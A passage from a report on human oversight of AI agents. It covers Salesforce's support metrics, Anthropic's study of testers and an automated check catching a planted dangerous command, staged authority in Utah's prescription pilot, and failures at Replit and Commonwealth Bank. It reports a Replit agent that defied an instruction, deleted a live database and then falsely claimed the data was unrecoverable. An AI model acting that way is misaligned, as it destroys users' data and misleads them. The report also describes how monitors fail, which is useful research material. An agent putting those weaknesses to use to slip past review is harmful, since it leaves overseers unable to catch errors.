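| April 2026 | 2.6 million | 63% |
| June 2026 | 4.3 million | 70% |
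| On the company's site in November 2026 | More than 5 million | More than 63% |

The April 2026 figure of 63% probably describes the agent around the end of 2025. Salesforce (2026) dates it to "a few months" after an early-2025 launch, but that cannot be right, because Marc Benioff, the chief executive, reported only 1.5 million enquiries over nine months when he presented results in 2025.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "resolved". In its guide to support metrics, Salesforce defines a resolution as an interaction that ends without a handoff to a human. If a customer reads a wrong answer, gives up and closes the window, the interaction would count as resolved. Salesforce counts an interaction as abandoned only if the customer leaves before asking anything. It separately tracks resolutions that customers confirm, which would be better evidence that the agent solved their problems.

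The published rates do not match that definition. In April 2025 only 4% of conversations went to a person, so 96% should have counted as resolved, not 84%. Salesforce must have used a stricter definition at the time or left some conversations out. The rate later fell to 63%, possibly because customers asked harder questions, more of them asked for a person, or the company changed how it counted. Salesforce does not explain which in its announcements.

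The two most recent rates are also hard to reconcile. Salesforce (2026) announced that the agent had resolved 70% of 4.3 million conversations by June, and Salesforce reports on its site that it had resolved 63% of 5 million by November. If both figures were right, the agent would have resolved only about a fifth of the conversations in between. The company probably counted differently or left an old percentage beside a new total. These rates therefore don't show whether the agent improved or got worse.

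The definition now affects what business customers pay. Since July 2026, Salesforce has offered a ready-made version of the agent that costs nothing when a customer asks for a human or gives negative feedback. In *Salesforce Is Putting Deflection-Era Customer Service on Notice*, Higginson reports that each resolution costs $2 and warns that a customer who does not ask for a person may still have the problem. Charging per resolution also gives the supplier a reason to discourage handoffs, so a buyer should check that its customers can reach a person easily.

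### Which questions go to people

Salesforce deliberately increased handoffs from the AI agent on its own site to employees. Staff at first celebrated a handoff rate of 1% but later raised it to 5%, according to VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load by 5%*. The agent sends every question about renewing a contract to an employee. It also passes reports of a service outage to an engineer, as Salesforce's *2 Million Conversations Handled by Agentforce, and We’re Just Getting Started* describes, and any customer can ask for a person. The rules for renewals and outages depend on the subject and the stakes, so they work even when the agent is overconfident. Unlike in ordinary exception review, the employee takes over the conversation instead of approving the agent's reply.

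Handoffs seem to be more common among the companies that buy Salesforce's agents. The rate held steady at 32% over fourteen months, according to Fitkin's *How We Decide When an Agent Hands Off to a Human*, a consultant's article on usage data that Salesforce released in August 2026. If a company's agents handle ten times as many conversations and still pass on 32%, its employees receive ten times as many cases. Salesforce itself had cut its support workforce from about 9,000 to about 5,000 by 2025, according to HR Dive.

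Salesforce employees used to read every conversation the agent had, after the customer had received the answers, but they had to stop when the volume reached thousands a week. According to Stauber, who works on the system at Salesforce, staff now write realistic test questions based on support records instead, and experts define what a good answer to each must contain. An AI system then marks the agent's answers as passing or failing, and employees examine the failures. In October 2025, 60% of first answers passed, and the share later reached 76%. An answer must be relevant, correct and complete to pass, so a correct answer can still fail.

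This method tests the agent regularly and shows the company where to improve it, but it has two gaps. Employees look mainly at answers that fail, so they may never see a wrong answer that the AI judge has passed. The score also covers only the first reply to an invented question, while a real conversation may go wrong later. In real conversations, usually only the customer sees an answer before anyone acts on it, and the customer asked because they did not know the answer.

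## How well human reviewers catch mistakes

To measure how many mistakes human approval stops, a researcher has to plant a mistake among the items reviewers see and count how many reviewers refuse to approve it. Anthropic commissioned such an experiment for Claude Code and published the result in August 2026.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Each worked in a test environment where Claude Code asked for permission before running commands. Partway through the session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

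Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model checks actions before they run. The second model blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Readers can work out from the published counts how often the two checks agreed.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
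| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks here, so that each could catch what the other missed, would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that the automated check let through, so they did even worse on those than on the rest.

Testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% of dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth request.

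With a catch rate this low, fewer reviews are worth paying for. In the refund example, a $1 check paid for itself when an error cost more than about $71. If the reviewer stops only 13.6% of errors, an error has to cost more than about $368 for the same check to be worthwhile.

### Why users question plans but not commands

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. The figure was 93% in March, when Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, because most commands are safe and even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. The experiment makes carelessness a much more plausible explanation.

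The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan usually comes before the work starts and is written in ordinary language. It concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than the AI does. A permission request interrupts other work, may be the fortieth that day, and shows a line of code whose effect can depend on files the user isn't looking at.

The 39% shows that many people read plans and respond to them. It doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes, because users may reject a sound plan when they prefer another approach, and Anthropic did not count how many bad plans they accept. The figure is also consistent with the Claude Code sessions in which users made most of the planning decisions and left most of the execution to the agent. Human review probably works better for deciding what an agent should do than for checking its individual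 steps.

Many users had already given up some or all of that filtering. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. Without an automated check, these users would realistically have had no check.

### How far to trust the result

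Anthropic has a commercial interest in the finding that people review poorly. It sells Claude Code and reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. However, it published the counts, and an outside vendor recorded the testers' choices.

The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve about six in ten of them.

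Anthropic's announcement also omits how many safe commands the automated check blocked in the experiment. This matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, but Anthropic does not report how many of those blocks were correct.

Evidence from real sessions supports the experiment's result but is weaker. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each action.

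Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though human reviewers in the experiment had a catch rate of only 13.6%. The automated check did better but still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, which is too many when one of them could destroy a company's data. The experiment also didn't test people who make one such decision a day and know it is serious, a very different situation from that of a tester facing the sixtieth routine request.

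### What changed for customers

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions for individual and Team plan customers, except users who had already chosen another default. Auto mode, also a form of exception review, is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval if it can't make progress.

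Anthropic kept auto mode optional on the Enterprise plan and on cloud platforms such as Amazon's and Google's to give administrators more time to examine the change. It planned to make auto mode the default there within about a month. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps for individuals and teams, and it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

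By early December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* described auto mode as the default for new versions of Claude Code, without limiting this to particular plans. Administrators can set a different default for their whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Some approval requests appear in every mode, including those for tools that an organisation has marked as needing approval. The guide suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

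A company can still have a person approve each action, but it now has to choose that setting, and many will probably keep the default.

### Automation bias and the policies that overlook it

The testers' behaviour is consistent with research on automation bias. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, summarised in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), found that mental load makes the bias worse. It also found the bias in people who had only one task, so giving reviewers fewer other duties may reduce the problem without removing it.

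Governments have nevertheless built rules on the assumption that review works. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by government, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. They defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. Training them, explaining the output to them or giving them the right to override it had not reliably solved this. Green also argues that such policies do harm, because they create a false sense of security that helps agencies adopt faulty systems and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when the systems fail.

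Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review both justifications before the agency could go ahead. This would put the burden of proof on whoever promises human review, a burden few companies or governments now accept. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is still becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy.

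### When people and AI do better together

Testing whether people refuse a dangerous command covers only part of what most business reviewers do, because they also have to improve on the AI's answer, by correcting a forecast or choosing a different candidate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

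On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies, and found the same pattern. The differences in this table are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

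| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Mostly older, non-generative AI | Generative AI |
| Comparisons | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 also measured AI alone |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The larger loss in 2026 doesn't show that collaboration has become worse, because the margins of error overlap. AI agents also did most of the newer analysis, from finding papers to extracting numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work.

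The most useful exception in the 2024 analysis is that adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people outperformed the AI. When the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

One group of experiments produced both results with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%. Together they reached 69%, four points below the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2025) describes a separate experiment in which radiologists had trouble with that judgement. They often overrode an AI tool's confident predictions, and on average the tool did not improve their performance.

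The type of task also mattered. Combining people and AI led to losses on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (−0.27). On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the average gain was 0.19, but with only 34 comparisons this could have been due to chance. Most business approvals are choices between fixed options, and the AI increasingly performs better than the person, so approvals tend to meet both of the conditions in which people added least.

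The experiments behind these averages mostly scored overall performance, in which each error typically counts the same, but in high-risk uses some errors do far more harm than others. A reviewer who turns ten correct $20 refunds into wrong ones and stops one $50,000 mistake would lower the score in such a study but save the shop a great deal of money. Dhanorkar and colleagues add that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, which differ from the work people do when they supervise agents.

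### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers have little reason to look when errors are rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who approves 100 a day meets one about every two weeks, and all the other checks end in approval. A Drexel University professor, quoted by Inc. Russia on the spread of AI at work, says a system can run reliably for months, so employees get used to checks that rarely change anything, but are then expected by their employer to step in when it fails.

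A heavy workload leaves reviewers less time for each check. Green made this point in the Financial Times about overseers with many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025). In a study of its own staff published in October 2026, Anthropic estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced, according to Inc. Russia. Agents also spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond. An employee who sees several agents waiting will feel pressure to approve quickly, even if no manager asks for speed.

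*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation and warns that it can exist long before a serious failure gets through. A company may therefore go a year without incidents and credit its reviewers, when the AI made no serious errors for them to catch.

Reviewers may also lack the information they need, or have so much that the important part is hard to find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. Participants missed small errors with large effects when using a display that listed the agent's steps and summarised them along the way. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not improve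 meaningfully.

Doing more research can also make reviewers more confident in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and let them check the claims online. Participants became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. GPT-4 is old, but the danger is greater with a newer model whose errors are harder to spot.

The last mechanism, loss of skill, takes months or years. Lisanne Bainbridge described it in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less able they are to take over when it fails. An accountant who has approved AI-prepared accounts for three years may no longer notice an entry that would once have looked wrong. None of the experiments above lasted long enough to measure this.

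### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, combine these mechanisms into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that approving an agent's work wears down the attention, judgement and expertise that people need to do it well. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

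The short-term part of the argument has good support, since it predicts the fall from 17% to 5% within a session. The long-term part has less, and the feedback loop remains a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link extended AI use to weaker critical thinking, developers' own accounts of tedious supervision, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of these measures whether someone who has supervised agents for a year catches fewer errors than before. Claude Code's records are mixed on this point, since experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often.

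Better AI might make the overall result safer even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an older agent makes five errors in 100 actions and an alert reviewer stops half of them, so 2.5 get through. A newer agent makes one error in 100 actions and its bored reviewer stops only 14% of errors, so about 0.9 get through. But if the company also uses the newer agent for ten times as many actions, about 8.6 errors get through, more than with the older agent. Whether weaker review does more harm depends on how fast use grows compared with reliability, and on how serious the remaining errors are.

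Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. This difference makes adaptation harder but not impossible. They also doubt that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because tired people do not read explanations closely and may trust a system more just because it offers one. The interface study supports this second argument, since people became more confident without becoming more accurate. The 2026 meta-analysis counts somewhat against it, because people gained more from AI that explained its output.

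The third objection is that AI will become reliable enough to make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. These are good reasons to keep some control over agents, but they do little to justify an approval step that catches almost no mistakes.

### Fewer and larger decisions

People who defend human review mostly accept that approving hundreds of small steps does not work. Their first remedy is to ask reviewers for fewer, more meaningful decisions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all its changes together, with software checking anything that needs no judgement. The best evidence for this idea is the difference between how often reviewers reject plans and how often they reject commands, but it comes from ordinary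 use, where plans and commands differ in many ways besides size.

The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This association is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The earlier analysis included only three such experiments. Still, the finding is consistent with the bird and hotel-review results, because each part of the work goes to whoever does it better.

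How many cases people must review depends partly on the AI system, and accuracy scores alone may not reveal the difference to a buyer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On the online shop's 2,000 refunds a week, the second system would need 192 fewer reviews each week.

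### Time, authority and expertise

Reviewers probably do better when they have a manageable workload and the power to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, and removing targets that reward volume. They also suggest separating roles so that whoever checks an output does not benefit from approving it. For example, a salesperson paid per contract should not approve contracts drafted by AI.

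There is little direct evidence for these changes. Reviewers catch fewer mistakes late in a session, which makes breaks sensible, but Anthropic did not test whether the catch rate recovers after one. Financial incentives seem to help little. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments from July 2026 with 3,132 people, who answered hard questions and could always say they did not know. When an AI gave them deliberately wrong suggestions, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for right answers and charging them for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

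There is better evidence that expertise helps. Anthropic found in its records of Claude Code that people who knew the subject recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings, and that this knowledge mattered more than programming skill. Recchia and colleagues reach a related conclusion from an earlier experiment, in which people who questioned a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Part of the benefit probably came from people who already knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

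A reviewer can keep an advantage over the AI by getting information it lacks, as when a shop employee phones the courier about a missing parcel. The authority to refuse a payment will not help the employee much without time to make that call.

### Planted errors

A company can measure its reviewers much as Anthropic measured its testers. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, a different task or more training. At the shop, a manager could add some wrong refunds to the queue each week, record which ones employees approve, and cancel those before the shop pays them.

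Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If employees stop 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 86%. If they stop 140 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 63% to 76%. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the agent makes, because an employee who spots every obviously excessive refund may still miss a refund of the correct amount that goes to the wrong customer.

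Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can expose weak review, which approval records cannot do, but it does not show that planting errors makes reviewers more careful. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. A company could reuse the results to judge employees' performance, and employees who know this may learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

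### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can also record their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation, so that it doesn't shape their first opinion. An October 2026 experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin at Anthropic casts some doubt on how long that independence lasts. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional farm advice programme. They made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. Without telling the analysts, the researchers had instructed each agent to argue for one option, picked at random, without misrepresenting the data.

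The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Those who had stated a preference before the agent made its case changed their choice 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, and 6% of the time when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% acknowledged the source.

Stating a view first may have helped a little. The agent's preference was random, so it should have matched an analyst's earlier view about half the time. If it did, analysts who had stated a view ended up choosing the agent's option in about 77% of decisions, compared with 86% overall. But the researchers did not assign people to state a view, so those who did may already have been more sure of themselves.

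Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since both options were defensible and its arguments were sound. The effect on the final advice was also smaller and, according to TecnoAndroid, not statistically significant in the researchers' main analysis. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured another approach. The experiment still shows that experienced people with time to think can adopt a system's preference without noticing, and a reviewer who has done so no longer provides an independent second opinion.

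A milder version is to show the reviewer arguments for both answers. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people, using questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Reading both sides improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. A company might accept that result if missed errors do it far more harm than needless corrections.

An independent first judgement also takes about as long as doing the work without AI, so it removes much of the saving that led the company to buy the system. It could make sense for a loan refusal or the $50,000 contract. To save time, the company could hide the AI's answer in only a random sample of cases. It could then compare the decisions in that sample with the rest to see how much the AI's answer changes what reviewers decide and, if it later learns the right answers, whether those changes are improvements.

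## How companies extend an AI system's authority and withdraw it after failures

A company can also use the records it keeps for testing its reviewers to decide when to review less. Salesforce's customers wanted people closely involved while trust built, but the study did not establish how long that period should last or what should end it. A company can settle both questions by extending the AI system's authority in stages, each only after the system passes a test the company set in advance.

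### A procedure in four stages

This is how the online shop might introduce its refund agent.

| Stage | What happens to a refund claim | What the shop measures | What permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run beside staff, without effect | An employee decides without seeing the agent's proposal | How often the two differ, and which was right | The agent makes no more errors than employees on each main type of claim |
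| Approve every action | The agent proposes and an employee approves or rejects before payment | Rejections, and the share of planted errors that employees stop | The estimated error rate is low enough for the money at stake |
| Review exceptions and samples | The agent pays ordinary claims, and employees check flagged claims and a random sample of the rest | Errors in the random sample | The error rate stays below a set limit for a set number of cases |
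| Act within limits | The agent pays up to $200 per claim and a fixed total per day | Complaints, reversed payments and a smaller random sample | No further stage, but a breach of the error limit returns that type of claim to prior approval |

Engineers call the first stage shadow mode. During this stage, the agent cannot harm a customer, and employees decide independently because they have not seen its answer. But shadow mode saves no money and can't show how customers react to the agent.

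The random sample matters most once the agent pays ordinary claims by itself, because it is then the only routine check on claims that nobody flagged.

The shop should write down what counts as a pass before it sees any results. Otherwise, a manager who has already promised savings will be tempted to pick out one good month and treat it as proof.

### How many clean cases are enough

If the agent's errors are independent and its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for p to find the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The answer is roughly 3/n, which they call the rule of three.

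| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A company that has watched an AI system make 250 decisions without an error can claim only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%. If one error turns up, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of cases, so showing a rate below 0.1% requires about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000.

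How long the trial must last depends on the stakes and on how quickly cases arrive. At a $1 review cost and a 70% catch rate, checking a $20 refund stops being worthwhile once the error rate is below about 7%. About 42 error-free claims are enough to show that, and the shop receives that many in about an hour. For the $50,000 contract, the error rate has to be below one in 1,400. Showing that takes about 4,200 error-free contracts, or eight years for a company that signs ten a week.

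A few good months in a trial prove little about how well an AI system makes rare, expensive decisions, so they can't justify ending human review. Customers who ask for permanent supervision of such decisions are being realistic.

### What weakens a clean record

The bound assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a fraction c of the errors, the bound becomes 3/(cn). For 250 cases with no detected errors, a 70% catch rate gives an upper bound of about 1.7% on the error rate. The 13.6% catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment raises it to about 9%.

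The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the trial. Suppose 10 of the 250 claims involved goods bought with a gift card. Even if the agent handled all 10 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for such claims would be about 26%, so it could be getting one gift-card refund in four wrong. If it is, and gift-card claims multiply after Christmas, the overall error rate will rise even though the agent hasn't changed. The shop also learns little more from fifty claims about one faulty batch of kettles than from a few, because the agent is likely to treat them all alike.

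Model updates are the hardest problem because the record covers only the old model. The new one may be better on average and still fail on claims the old one handled well. At little expense, the shop can rerun stored claims through the new version, compare the answers, and require prior approval again for any type of claim where they differ. Discarding the whole record after every update would be safer but impractical with suppliers that release new models every few months.

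### Utah's prescription pilot

The best-documented public example of giving an AI system authority in stages is in Utah, where a system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The AI checks the answers against a national pharmacy database, then recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The service launched in January 2026 as a trial, for which the state can suspend some of its rules.

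The signed terms, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), require doctors to review every renewal for the first 250 patients, across all categories of medication, before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards, and from then on they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fortune (2026) carried the account of Doctronic's co-founder, who put the initial requirement much higher, at 250 renewals in each category of medication.

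The agreement's drug list covers at least nine categories, so 250 reviews for each would mean at least 2,250 reviews. The list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients in total would average little more than one per drug, and even a perfect first phase would provide almost no evidence about the less common drugs.

Doctronic's AI may only renew existing prescriptions, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a treatment, change a dose, handle controlled substances, or renew injectable drugs or short courses of antibiotics. It must pass a case to a doctor when it finds conflicting information, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any time.

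The pilot had no stage in which the AI assessed renewals alongside doctors without its decisions taking effect. In its proposal, Doctronic relied instead on a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations that its founders had co-written. The AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of them, but treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a commentary in a medical journal, also found that the evidence before launch was limited.

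### What the doctors' reviews found

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They considered 31% of the AI's referrals overcautious.

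A second doctor looked at the disputed renewals. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals in 1,000 requests, the first doctor would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would satisfy neither doctor.

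The 97% agreement rate is generous because the second doctor reviewed only disputed cases, which could only raise the rate. Checking a sample of the renewals that the first doctor had accepted might have revealed mistakes. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

Agreement between the AI and the doctors also can't reveal missing information, because the doctors judged renewals on what the AI had gathered. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) listed information that a full medical record may contain but the pharmacy database does not, including kidney tests, hospital discharge notes and a recent pregnancy. A patient whose kidneys have begun to fail might not mention it, and the AI and the doctor would then agree on the wrong answer. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage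 patients to connect their records, but did not make this compulsory, partly because many ordinary renewals are based on no better information.

The agreement names the measures but sets no pass mark, so nobody outside the pilot can tell whether 91% or 97% is good enough. Utah's later agreements are more precise. An undated briefing by the Utah Department of Commerce gives the terms for Legion, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) give the terms for Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams.

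| Pilot | Doctors review before issue | Doctors review afterwards | Later checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% a month | No number in the agreement |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Agreement above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stop" |

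Doctronic's results would have failed Legion's first test on either count, if both pilots define agreement the same way. But a very high pass mark may require more agreement than doctors reach with each other. In *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical licensing board, Utah state officials reported that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors differ on one renewal in eleven, even a flawless system will sometimes disagree with the doctor who checks it. A better test would count only disagreements that could hurt a patient.

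Nolla's rule comes closer to this. A hard stop is a sign that the patient should not have the drug, and the AI must refer any such case to a doctor. If it misses even one, it cannot move to the next phase. However, the test is weaker when fewer hard stops occur. If ten of the first 100 patients have one and the AI spots all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

The monthly samples at the end are a weak safeguard against rare errors. If five of 1,000 renewals in a month are wrong, a 5% sample has about a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about 41%. A company could improve those odds without more reviews by sampling blood thinners more heavily than allergy tablets.

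### How Utah changed the terms

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news, according to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In April, 11 of its 14 members asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a doctor still approved every renewal. That answer was reasonable for the first phase, but the board was worried about the later phases.

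Two weeks later, the state's AI office proposed to narrow the AI's authority drug by drug. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. The AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding before renewing any of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and send any patient who reported one to a doctor. The office also proposed requiring a doctor's visit at about day 90 and up-to-date laboratory results for these drugs. Doctronic's list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory tests, so the original selection was too loose.

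The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The state later reported that the terms had changed and one drug had been removed, but HealthDay reported that two had been removed.

The state withdrew some of the system's authority because outside testers had found possible weaknesses to deliberate misuse. No known injury prompted these changes. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements between AI and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most.

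Doctronic told AP in July that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare. That article says doctors will check 10% of cases in the next phase, but the agreement requires them to review every case afterwards. The state can amend the agreement in writing, but cutting the reviews to 10% would remove most of the evidence the middle phase is meant to collect.

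Doctronic may also change the AI during the trial. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more of the cases it had referred too cautiously. This would spare some patients a needless referral to a doctor, but the earlier 91% agreement rate did not include those cases and would not apply to them. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warned in the journal commentary of "scope creep", in which a supplier makes large changes after approval with less scrutiny than the original product received.

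### Four companies that reversed course

Utah tightened its rules before any reported harm. Companies more often do it afterwards.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent could change both the program and the live database. Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

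Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the product would automatically separate test databases from live ones. He also promised to make restoration easier and to add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Lemkin's ban had existed only as an instruction to the agent, whereas separate databases keep an agent away from live data whether or not it follows instructions.

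In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, announced 45 job cuts after introducing a voice bot to answer customers' calls, and said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the affected employees keep them.

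This could have happened even if the voice bot had never given a wrong answer. The bank had measured the calls the bot took but had not properly measured the remaining work, and it moved to cut the staff who could have taken calls back.

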